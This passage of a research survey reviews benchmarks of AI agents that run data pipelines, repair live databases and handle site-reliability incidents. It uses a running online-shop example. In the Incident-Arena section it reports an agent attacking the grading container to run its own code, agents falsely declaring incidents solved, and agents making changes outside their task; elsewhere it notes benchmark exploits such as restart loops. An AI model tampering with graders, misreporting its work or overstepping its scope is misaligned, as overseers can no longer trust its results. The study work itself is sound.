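The agent did much better on single columns than on whole tables, getting about three-quarters of the columns right on the corrected benchmark. A simpler agent with the same model also passed 66 data models, but not exactly the same ones. The full run with SWE-Agent cost $343, or about $3.40 per pipeline. Jin and colleagues spent three to five hours on each pipeline when they prepared the benchmark. An agent that does most of this work for a few dollars is useful even if a person has to correct some of the columns, provided the person can tell which ones are wrong.

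### Wrong tables that look right

Telling which columns are wrong is difficult, because most of the agent's errors were valid SQL. Of the 442 mismatched columns that Zanoli and colleagues attributed to the agent, 221 had faulty logic, such as a wrong formula, and 157 had the wrong kind of join. A join combines rows from two tables. Suppose the mug shop has three orders:

| Order | Customer | Total | Payments in the payment service |
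|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $40 | $25 and $15 |
| 2 | Anna | $20 | $20 |
| 3 | Ben | $40 | None, because Ben paid by bank transfer |

The agent writes this query:

```
SELECT o.customer, SUM(o.total) AS revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.id
GROUP BY o.customer;
```

The join pairs each order with every payment for it. Anna paid for order 1 in two parts, so the order appears twice and the query adds its $40 twice. Ben's order has no payment, so the join drops it.

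| Customer | Correct revenue | Result of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | $60 | $100 |
| Ben | $40 | No row |
| Total | $100 | $100 |

In this example the two errors cancel out, so the total is right. The owner could compare it with her accounts, find nothing wrong, and then send Anna a discount meant for the best customers while leaving Ben out. To fix the query, the agent can add up the payments for each order before the join, so that no order appears twice, and use a left join, which keeps orders without a payment. Someone still has to decide whether an unpaid order counts as revenue.

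A simple test that every order appears exactly once after the join would have caught both errors. dbt can run such tests every time it rebuilds a table. An agent can write them too, but they may be based on the same misunderstanding of what revenue means. A few figures that the owner has worked out by hand are a better check.

Loading can produce the same kind of error. In 12 ELT-Bench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started a copying job that had already run. Each run can add another full copy of the data, so a table that should have 100 rows could have 300 after three runs. Airbyte would still list all three jobs as successful, and revenue calculated from the table would be triple the correct figure. Jin and colleagues noticed the error by comparing row counts with the source.

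*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid query and a correct final answer don't show whether an agent knew what its query would do. The benchmark therefore gives a model a set of records and a MongoDB search filter, and the model must predict exactly which records the filter will match. For example, a filter for orders whose status is not "paid" also matches orders with no status. An agent that used this filter in a report would get the report wrong, and an agent that used it to delete unpaid orders would also delete every order from before the shop recorded a status.

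### Changing a table while the shop is open

A database's schema defines its tables and columns, and engineers call a change to it a migration. One task in a study by Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, is to add a required currency field to an online shop's live orders. For the mug shop, which has so far sold only in dollars, the agent might write:

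```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency text;
UPDATE orders SET currency = 'USD';
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN currency SET NOT NULL;
```

The first command adds an empty column, the second fills it for existing orders, and the third makes it required. If a customer places an order between the second and third commands, that order has no currency and the third command fails. If nobody does, the third command succeeds, but every new order then fails because the shop's code doesn't send a currency. The agent therefore has to deploy code that sends a currency with each new order before it runs the third command.

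A default value avoids both problems. If the first command includes `NOT NULL DEFAULT 'USD'`, PostgreSQL enters dollars whenever the code omits the currency. But if the shop starts selling in euros and one part of the code still omits the currency, the database will record those orders as dollars, and the revenue table will be wrong without any error message.

Kaya and colleagues also include a migration that fails midway. The changes it leaves behind depend on the database. In PostgreSQL, the agent can put all three commands in a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. MySQL makes each schema change permanent immediately, so after a failure at the third command the new column remains, and rerunning the script fails at the first command. In PostgreSQL, though, adding a column locks the table until the transaction ends, so customers can't place or view orders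 while the second command works through a million rows.

MongoDB doesn't normally require every record to have the same fields, so a "required" field means something different there. Kaya and colleagues therefore left the migration task out of their main analysis. Their agents used small open models, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks on MongoDB and two other systems that don't use SQL, Valkey and Kafka. Part of the difficulty came from the interface the researchers built for each system, so the figures are weak evidence about larger models.

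### Repairing a live database

According to Brent Ozar's *Production DBA* (2021), a database administrator keeps databases backed up, well configured, patched, secure and fast. Recent benchmarks focus on one part of this job, finding and repairing a fault while customers are using the database.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets up 106 scenarios on live PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. An agent has to find the cause of a problem among business logs, other users' activity and thousands of series of measurements. Like NetConfArena, it grades the result instead of the agent's commands.

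A run counts as a "Safe Pass" if the agent respects the scenario's safety constraints and either the database measurably recovers or the fault disappears. One such constraint is to stay within the scope of the task. An agent that made the mug shop faster by deleting old orders should not get a Safe Pass. Kaya and colleagues took some of the mistakes in their study from DBA-Bench's list of scope violations.

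Eight automated systems attempted every scenario once. Six were built on general models, and two were specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5. On average, they diagnosed 32.7 per cent of the faults, repaired 19.6 per cent and repaired 12.4 per cent safely. If every Safe Pass is also a repair, as the definition suggests, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint. The best system safely repaired 19 scenarios (17.9 per cent), while human administrators repaired 99 (93.4 per cent).

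The automated systems did poorly even on the scenarios that Chen, Jiang and their co-workers had labelled easy, averaging 19.6 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent on the hard ones. The benchmark dates from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the systems and human administrators may have narrowed since.

### Scoring a repair by speed

*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on similar work in November 2026. The benchmark has 454 faults, 236 in PostgreSQL and 218 in MySQL. Language models constructed the faults from administrators' manuals and a company's incident records, and an administrator with five years' experience reviewed them. For the test, the researchers selected the cases that an agent based on OpenAI's older o3 model had handled worst, so it is harder than a random sample of the faults.

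For each fault, the agent gets a user's complaint, the queries that have become slow or stopped working, and administrator access to the database. After at most 20 steps it submits a report and a repair script, and it may also submit a faster version of the queries. The harness recreates the fault in a fresh container, runs the script and times the queries. If they took t₀ seconds before the fault and take t₁ after the repair, then r = t₁ / t₀, and the repair score R is:

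| Result | R |
|---|---|
| Queries fail, change their meaning or take at least 8 times as long | 0 |
| 1 ≤ r < 8 | 80 − 10(r − 1) |
| 0.2 ≤ r < 1 | 80 + 20(1 − r) |
| r < 0.2 | 100 |

A language model also gives the report a mark D from 0 to 100, and the overall score is S = 0.7R + 0.3D. If queries that took 60 seconds before the fault take 60 seconds again after the repair, R is 80, and a perfect report brings S to 86. If they take 180 seconds after the repair, R is still 60, and S can reach 72. A score of 56 therefore doesn't mean the agent repaired 56 per cent of the faults.

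| Agent | PostgreSQL | MySQL | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simple loop | 56.8 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 53.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, simple loop | 43.6 | 46.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, simple loop | 42.3 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, simple loop | 41.4 | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3, simple loop | 39.4 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| DBAIOps with GPT-6 Astra | 23.3 | 11.0 | 20.6 |
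| D-Bot with GPT-6 Astra | 20.1 | Not supported | 20.1 |

DBAIOps and D-Bot were designed for database diagnosis but scored less than half as high as a simple loop using the same model. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because both only write reports. Zhao and colleagues had a language model turn each report into a repair script, which neither system could test and correct. DBAIOps's overall score is also inconsistent with its two separate scores, which would average about 17 over all the cases.

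Database agents had looked better in their developers' own tests. *DBAIOps* (2025) reports beating the best earlier systems by 35 per cent at finding root causes. In *DBAgent*, Chen, Chen and colleagues likewise report that a model they trained for database operations beat its strongest rival by 23 per cent on their own benchmark. Four of them also worked on DBA-Bench, where no automated system scored more than 17.9 per cent. A company choosing a database agent should give more weight to tests that the agent's developers didn't design.

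### Sessions that kept coming back

Zhao and colleagues sorted the cases where queries failed or stayed at least 20 per cent slower than normal by type of problem. In both harnesses, the queries ran correctly but too slowly in more than half of GPT-6 Astra's cases. The agent had usually dealt with the main cause and then stopped without properly checking the speed. For most of the other agents, queries that failed or timed out were one of the two most common problems.

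One run with GPT-6 Astra in the simple loop shows how this happens. Someone had opened a transaction in a PostgreSQL database and never finished it. A schema change was waiting for that transaction, and later queries that only read the table were waiting behind the schema change. A migration like the one for the currency column can bring down a shop this way even if its commands are correct. Four programs were also repeatedly updating many rows, eight more were running heavy analyses, and the database's settings limited the memory and other resources the queries could use.

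The agent inspected the locks, closed the blocking sessions and refreshed the statistics that PostgreSQL uses to plan queries. This made the database slightly faster. But the agent spent four of its ten steps investigating and closing sessions without stopping the four programs that opened them, and the programs reconnected and continued their updates.

A human administrator who commented on the run had three objections. Closing an active session can destroy somebody's unfinished work, so the agent should have arranged this with the people responsible. It should have traced the updates to the program that sent them and limited their number there. When the database stayed slow, it should have checked the settings and what else was using the machine. A better prompt could cover the last two points, but the agent can't consult the people responsible unless the harness gives it a way to contact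 them.

### Where the two benchmarks agree

In both benchmarks, agents found faults more easily than they repaired them. In DBA-Bench, the systems diagnosed about a third of the faults and repaired a fifth. In DiagDBench, the agent in the run above identified the recurring updates but did not stop them. Neither benchmark's results support letting current agents operate an important database without supervision.

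DBA-Bench and DiagDBench treat safety very differently. In DBA-Bench, a repair that breaks a safety constraint doesn't count as a Safe Pass. In DiagDBench, safety makes up a tenth of the report mark, and the report makes up 30 per cent of the total, so an agent with a safety mark of zero loses only 3 points out of 100. An agent could therefore do well on DiagDBench by closing every session that slows the database. DBA-Bench's Safe Pass is more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent work on its orders database.

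DiagDBench has newer models and more cases but no human result, so it can't show how close GPT-6 Astra comes to a human administrator. Running GPT-6 Astra on DBA-Bench would show this. However, Zhao and colleagues describe DBA-Bench as having 241 cases on two databases, PostgreSQL and TiDB, so it has probably grown since July, and a new result might not be directly comparable with the 17.9 per cent.

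Agents in both benchmarks can also see more than many agents in companies can. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that helped a software developer with a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for the other. The company's access controls kept the agent from seeing the list of locks and the current contents of the rows, and a person had to run each query for it through a read-only connection. The agent's guesses were reasonable, but it had no evidence to choose between them. Read-only access to the locks would have helped the agent without letting it close any sessions.

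## Diagnosing and repairing live services

When the mug shop stops taking orders, the cause may be the database, the network, a full disk or a new release. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live services available and repairing them when they fail. Companies usually keep an engineer on call to respond to alerts. An agent that takes over this job has to group the alerts, find the cause, choose a repair, check that the service has recovered, and then stop.

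Suppose version 1.5 of the shop goes online on a Friday afternoon. By mistake, it lets each running copy hold 60 database connections instead of 20. The two copies can now open 120 in total, but PostgreSQL accepts only about 100. Checkouts start to fail in the evening, when traffic rises. The owner receives four alerts about errors and slow pages, and a fifth about a backup disk that is nearly full.

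| Step | What the agent should do | A mistake that can pass for success |
|---|---|---|
| Group the alerts | Separate the checkout alerts from the disk warning | Clear the backup disk and report the incident as solved |
| Find the cause | Notice what version 1.5 changed | Blame the database, which is only enforcing its limit |
| Choose a repair | Go back to version 1.4 | Restart the shop, which helps until the connections run out again |
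| Check recovery | Watch checkouts under evening traffic and look for duplicate orders | Load the front page once |
| Stop | Leave the settings alone | Keep adjusting the database until something else breaks |

### Grouping the alerts

In most benchmarks the agent is told that there is an incident, but in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) it has to work this out from the alerts. The benchmark runs a live application for about 90 minutes and introduces around sixty faults, many of which overlap. Every two minutes the agent receives all the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. In the three test applications, between 39 and 76 per cent of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

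Two of the methods they tested differ only in what groups the alerts. In the first, a language model reads the alerts and the latest logs and returns the groups, causes and repairs in a single call. The second, Keep-agent, uses the same prompt and logs, but Keep, an open-source program for managing alerts, first groups alerts that name the same object, such as a service. Grouping the alerts with Keep first raised the share of faults grouped correctly from 42.6 to 77.5 per cent with the model Kimi K2.5, and from 19.9 to 65.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. A script that used no language model reached 65.8 per cent.

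The test for grouping is lenient. A fault counts if one of the agent's incidents contains at least one of the fault's alerts, provided that the agent hasn't used the same incident for another fault. Still, the comparison is a good argument for leaving this step mostly to rules, which are also cheaper. But because the rules group alerts by object, they would probably file the alerts that name the mug shop and those that name its database as two incidents, and the agent would have to discover that both have the same cause.

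### Finding the cause

The first live benchmarks for this work appeared in 2025. AIOpsLab tested agents separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing each failure. *ITBench* (Jha et al.) reported that the best models of the time resolved only 11.4 per cent of its SRE scenarios. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported that both benchmarks had flaws an agent could exploit. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could clear the alert by restarting programs in a loop without fixing anything. In both benchmarks, it could also find and switch off the program causing the fault.

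SREGym hides that program. It has 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. Each problem is a single incident, and some incidents combine several faults. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began rather than one the fault only affected. These grades agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Programs check the repair on the running system.

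Clark and colleagues ran every problem twice, once in a quiet system and once with distractions, such as an unrelated program that briefly crashes and recovers by itself.

| Agent and model | Diagnosed | Repaired | Both | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
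| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The highest scores for diagnosis and repair come from different agents, so 60.7 per cent is the better measure of what one agent could do. Stratus, an agent built for site reliability engineering, repaired slightly more than Claude Code with the same model, probably because it can undo a failed repair and try again. It used just over half as many tokens because it filters the monitoring data before passing it to the model. The paper dates from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

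Distractions lowered every agent's diagnosis score, mostly by about ten points. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the distraction. An agent that began with the mug shop's backup disk could make the same mistake.

Agents also did badly when the fault was in a layer they seldom looked at. In one problem, a disk occasionally failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither looked at the system log or the disk's health report. In another, an application gave up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. Every request timed out during a brief shortage of processor time, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage ended, which engineers call a metastable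 failure. The agents usually found the retry setting, but none connected it with the resource limit that had triggered the retries.

Claude Code diagnosed and repaired the failure in only 28.2 per cent of runs on the 13 problems with such new kinds of failure, compared with 60.8 per cent on the 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. The size of this gap is uncertain, because Claude Code scored 48.7 per cent on the same 13 problems when distractions were added, and distractions are very unlikely to have made them easier. Each of the two scores on these 13 problems comes from just 39 runs.

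Agents can already diagnose common faults well enough to be useful. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that can read a company's Kubernetes state, metrics, logs and message queues but cannot change anything. When an alert arrives in the company's Slack channel, the agent investigates and replies with its findings. In a test cluster, it named the cause of all ten faults that the researchers introduced, though reviewers found two of the diagnoses incomplete. Three of the faults set off the same alert, so the agent could not have guessed their causes from the alert's name.

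Seven of the agent's 82 requests for data failed, all because it lacked a permission or credential. Missing access also limited its diagnosis of a real incident at the company. The agent correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download a container image, but it had no access to AWS, where an automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image. An engineer reading the report had no way to tell that it omitted the underlying cause.

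Ten faults in one company's test cluster are far too few to predict how the agent would do elsewhere. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) covers more complex Kubernetes incidents, and the best models available in May 2026 scored below 50 per cent on it.

### Choosing a repair

Restarting a program is the most common repair in site reliability engineering, and it often works. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the cases where it doesn't. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop running on Kubernetes, with logs, events and measurements from before, during and after each fault. A model must use this record to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a repair operation and its target. For example, if a bad routing rule sends the shop's requests to the wrong place, the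 model should restore the old rule, because a restart would leave the bad one in force.

The strongest results came from five models that also received reference material retrieved for each incident. They named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 per cent of incidents but gave a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 per cent. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault, their repairs were invalid in 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of cases, compared with 59.1 to 75.3 per cent without the reference material.

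| Type of fault | Valid repairs, by model |
|---|---|
| Processor overload | 100% |
| Crashed program, network delay | 92–100% |
| Aborted web requests | 33–100% |
| Web requests that return errors | 15–75% |
| Memory shortage | 29–65% |
| Failed name lookups (DNS), two types | 0% |

The models did well when the right fix was to restart the program or run an extra copy of it. In about two-thirds of the invalid plans, they chose the wrong operation, and most of the others were missing something necessary. They rarely chose the wrong target.

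DNS faults account for 480 of the 755 invalid plans, because they make up 96 of the 302 incidents and none of the five models solved any of them. On the remaining incidents, the models gave a valid repair 73 per cent of the time. The models may not understand DNS, or the expected answer may have been too specific, since the plan had to name the exact connection to repair.

The researchers created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disturbs a system on purpose, and this raises a similar doubt. Clark and colleagues object that such tools produce symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only real fix is to turn the tool off. Qi and colleagues did replay one model's plans on a live cluster, and all 146 plans they had already judged valid restored the service. They did not count the plans they had rejected, so the replay cannot show whether any of those would have worked.

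The models in this study also had only one try. An agent on a live system can see that a restart hasn't helped and try something else. In SREGym, agents repaired the system in 68 to 89 per cent of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 per cent of runs with a wrong one. Without distractions, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The invalid repairs that Qi and colleagues counted are therefore best read as first choices. A wrong first choice still wastes time and can do further damage to a live service.

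Engineers seem to share this caution. Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers who work on incidents at the company, and all six relied on the agent's diagnosis but doubted its suggested fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". The doubts had some basis, since two of the ten sets of suggestions were unusable. One of these told the engineer to look in Amazon's registry for an image that came from Docker Hub.

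### Checking that the service has recovered

A repair can look successful for a few minutes and then fail. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, with 20 tasks on three applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, the business software ERPNext, and the online shop Saleor. Simulated users keep working while the agent investigates. The agent has an hour and limited permissions, and it declares when it considers the incident over.

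The system must then pass two gates. In the outcome gate, the harness measures the service for three minutes under fresh traffic. Speed, error rate and the share of useful responses must stay within limits the researchers measured on the healthy system. In the safety gate, the harness restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. In the mug shop, an agent that restarted version 1.5 would fail the outcome gate once the connections ran out, and one that deleted the waiting orders to reduce the load would fail the safety gate.

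Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails. They then ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, three times per task and level, for 3,000 attempts in total.

| Model | Passed, all effort levels | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | $3.99 |
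| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | $1.49 |

The best single setting was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level. The paper gives its score as 64.3 per cent in the abstract, 65 per cent in the conclusion and 60.0 per cent in the detailed results. With 60 attempts per setting, these figures differ by at most three attempts. The number of failures also varies between tables, so the counts are approximate. With only 20 tasks, the order of the top models could easily change on a different set of tasks.

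Many attempts failed for several reasons at once. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not last through the restart or the next trigger. This can happen when an agent changes a running program's settings but not the file it reads at startup, as with the disk missing from `/etc/fstab`. In 448 failures, the agent changed something outside its task, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Other researchers have found that agents make similar changes outside the task when instructions are vague.

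Another common error was making only part of the necessary repair when a task had more than one fault. This happened in 595 attempts, and in 549 of them the agent still declared the incident over. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

An agent can check its repair and still wrongly conclude that it worked. Fu and colleagues modified a task so that a hidden program restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem. Each time, it had successfully written a test record during the fraction of a second when the database worked. A single successful write is weak evidence of recovery, and repeating the write for a minute would have revealed the fault.

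The checks must also be out of the agent's reach. In an early version of the benchmark, the researchers forgot to include some instructions for submitting a result. Claude Opus 5 responded by attacking the grading container and managed to run its own code there. It is unclear how often agents tried to cheat in the final version, because the judging models disagreed. Among the attempts that all four judges graded, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0 per cent as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3 per cent.

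### Knowing when to stop

The agents in Incident-Arena usually identified a correct action early. Half of those that took one did so within about three minutes, and the other correct actions generally followed soon after. In 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with usable records (55 per cent), the agent carried out every action in the reference repair. Only 59 per cent of those attempts passed, and the other 672 failed.

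About half of the 672 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent declared the incident over while a restart was still under way or a queue of delayed messages was still emptying. More often, the fault had left damage that the repair didn't remove. In the mug shop, customers may have clicked "pay" several times while checkouts were failing. Reverting to version 1.4 stops new errors, but any duplicate orders remain until someone deletes them. Most of these systems did not recover during the three minutes of measurement, so waiting a little longer would not have been enough without also looking for damage.

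Nearly all the others failed the safety gate. Fu and colleagues describe these agents as undoing their own success. That description fits the 38 attempts in which the agent set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. It fits the largest group less well. Those 145 agents moved a disruptive maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, which looks more like a repair that was never quite right.

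Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 per cent for agents that kept making changes. Agents that declared the incident over within two minutes of the repair passed 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for those that took ten minutes or more. When Fu and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the agents that finished quickly did better in eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, so harder tasks don't explain the difference.

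Agents stop too soon, yet they do worse when they take longer. This may be because those that took longer often spent the time changing things. The failures may also have caused the longer runs, since an agent has good reason to continue when it detects that the service is still failing. Fu and colleagues compared only finished runs, so they can't separate the two explanations. A harness could do so by blocking further changes once the agent tries to finish, measuring the service under load for several minutes, and letting the agent resume only if the measurements are bad. This would also be a sensible rule for a real service.

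Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Across the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest level to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The gain in pass rate is small enough to be due to chance. Muse Spark 1.3 was an exception, improving from 23 to 42 per cent. More reasoning can help an agent work out what is wrong, but most of the agents already knew that. They lacked information they could get only from the running system, such as whether the queue was still growing.

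### Sixty overlapping faults

In SREGym and Incident-Arena, each incident ends before the agent starts afresh on the next. SRE-Marathon tests what happens when new faults keep arriving. Many come from code or configuration changes that, like version 1.5 of the mug shop, pass the usual tests before release. The agent can repair these faults by going back to the old version.

Each fault can earn credit at three stages. Let a be 1 if the agent grouped the fault's alerts correctly, b be 1 if it named the right service and the exact thing at fault, and c be 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. With N faults, the score is

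S = 100 · (1 − d/2) · (1/N) · Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action at any point in the run, such as reading a protected password, and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the mug shop has three faults:

| Fault | a | b | c | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 uses too many connections: grouped, located and repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The shop calls the payment service on a wrong port: grouped and located | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
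| The web server has too little memory: grouped only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The credits add up to 2, so the score is 100 · 2/3 = 66.7. One attempt at a forbidden action would halve the score to 33.3, even if the system blocked it. An agent that located a fault without first grouping the fault's alerts would get no credit for locating it.

The formula weights diagnosis so heavily that an agent could score 66.7 by grouping and locating every fault without repairing any. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 had the highest score, 41.3, and almost none of it came from repairs. The script without a language model came second with 33.5. It follows a fixed table, for example rolling back to the previous version when the error rate is high. Codex scored 8.1 with Kimi K2.5 and 20.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Code scored about 14 with either model.

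No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, and it did so for three. For most methods, more than half of the actions were on a service with an active fault, but the remedy was usually wrong or late. In one run, a release pointed to a container image that didn't exist. Claude Code found the right service, tried two configuration changes that had no effect, and submitted a patch that the system rejected. It then rolled the service back to the previous version two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

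Tian and colleagues compared the service that customers received with a run in which nobody intervened, and found that some agents made it worse. Codex with Kimi K2.5 left customers with 32 per cent more slow or failed requests than if it had done nothing, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna left them with 14 per cent fewer. Much of these differences may be due to chance, because each method ran only once per application. One agent's score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three different sequences of faults on the same application.

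No ordinary company has sixty faults in an hour, with about six active at once on average, and Tian and colleagues say they designed the schedule as a stress test. The benchmark also removed most faults after four to twelve minutes, so an agent that gets a turn every two minutes has only two to six turns before such a fault disappears. A human engineer might not repair many either, but the study has no human results for comparison. The repair figure therefore mostly measures speed under extreme pressure, and a company with two incidents a week can learn little from it about its own risk.

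Tian and colleagues also tried lighter runs with a simple agent loop and Kimi K2.5:

| Faults in the run | Grouped | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 25.4 |

In the lighter runs the faults stayed until the end, so the agent had more time for each. The table therefore can't separate the effect of more faults from the effect of less time. It does show that the agent lost its ability to repair faults long before it lost its ability to group alerts. Even with only ten faults and until the end of the run to fix them, it repaired fewer than one in five.

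Tian and colleagues also tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep each run below eight dollars, and they say neither is the most capable available. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two best models in Incident-Arena, might do considerably better. But they would face the same two-minute intervals, and the GPT-6 models ran out of time in Incident-Arena more often than most others.

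### Operations agents on the market

AWS offers AWS DevOps Agent for this work, and Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent. Clark et al. and Tian et al. both list the two products but tested neither, and Incident-Arena covers only general coding agents. These benchmarks therefore don't test either provider's claims that its agent finds causes quickly or shortens incidents. They do suggest that a buyer who is told how often an agent finds the cause also needs to know how often its repairs survived a restart and whether it changed anything else.

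Two other companies have at least used a public test, SREGym, when releasing their products: Devin Oncall, which answers alerts first and calls a person when necessary, and Datadog's SRE model, Scout 1.0. Outsiders can repeat the test, but the companies still decide which results to publish.

Independent results for specialised agents are mixed. Stratus did about as well as Claude Code on SREGym and used fewer tokens. OpenSRE, an open-source SRE agent at an early stage of development, scored 3.7 and 8.3 on SRE-Marathon, lower than general coding agents with the same models. Senja and colleagues mention OpenDerisk, a system that carries out more than 60,000 diagnoses a day, but that number measures how much the system is used rather than how many of its diagnoses are right.

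A company can get much of the benefit without letting an agent repair anything. The six engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed estimated that the agent's diagnosis saved them 20 to 30 minutes when they didn't know the affected system well, and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems. Some also used it to decide whether to get up for an alert at night. None of them wanted the agent to act entirely on its own, but they would give it more power gradually, starting with a short list of approved commands and later allowing repairs that a person confirms first.

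## How fast the abilities have spread and where they lag

Researchers have now tested agents on every part of the mug shop's technology stack. Each team chose its own tasks, models and definition of success, so higher scores on routers than on databases don't show that agents are better with routers.

### The latest result for each layer

| Layer | Test, and what counts as success | Best result | Date | Leading models tested? |
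|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud resources | Updated IaC-Eval: a Terraform file passes three checks | 84.4%, GPT-4o with documentation and retries | July 2026 | No |
| Networks | NetConfArena: a small emulated network passes every test | 85.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | No, only Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 |
| Deployment | FDE-Bench: the rebuilt application passes every check | 75.0%, Gemini 3.6 Flash | September 2026 | Only in a small side trial |
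| Servers and clusters | InfraBench: the finished system passes every check | 77.8%, Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Anthropic's yes, OpenAI's no |
| Data pipelines | ELT-Bench-Verified: every column of a finished table is right | 32.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | No |
| Databases | DiagDBench: points for the repair and the report | 56.2 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | Yes |
| Live services | Incident-Arena: the service recovers and the repair lasts | 59.0%, GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | Yes |

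The table leaves out GPT-4o's 93 per cent on the Terraform tasks, because the model had seen the rules that graded it.

A Terraform file can pass its three checks without anyone creating a server, whereas FDE-Bench rebuilds the whole application and tests it. DiagDBench awards points instead of counting repaired faults. The models also differ in age. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do far better on the same Terraform tasks. In July 2026 Ding and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on a selection of their FDE-Bench tasks, and it solved 14 of the 15 that produced a valid result. They picked the tasks by hand and later revised some of them, so the result doesn't belong in the table, but it suggests 75 per cent is not the limit.

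Benchmark builders decide how hard their tests are, so a low score may only mean that they chose hard tasks. Ding and colleagues aimed for the best agent to solve 35 to 60 per cent of their tasks at release. Gao and colleagues want strong agents to complete about half of the tasks in the next version of InfraBench, and the DiagDBench team picked the cases that an older agent had handled worst. InfraBench applies one set of rules to several layers, but seven of its 12 tasks concern distributed systems and only one concerns hardware, so Gao and colleagues decline to rank the layers.

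Human results on the same tasks would make the rows easier to compare. In DBA-Bench, human administrators safely repaired nearly all of the faults, so the automated systems' low scores there can't be due to impossible tasks.

### Repeated measurements on a fixed test

To see how fast agents are improving, one has to give the same tasks to older and newer models.

| Fixed test | Older model | Newer model |
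|---|---|---|
| Updated IaC-Eval, no documentation or retries | GPT-4o: 41.4% | GPT-5.4: 62.4% |
| ELT-Bench before its correction, finished tables | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 22.7% |
| InfraBench, perfect attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 36.1% | Claude Sonnet 5: 63.9% |
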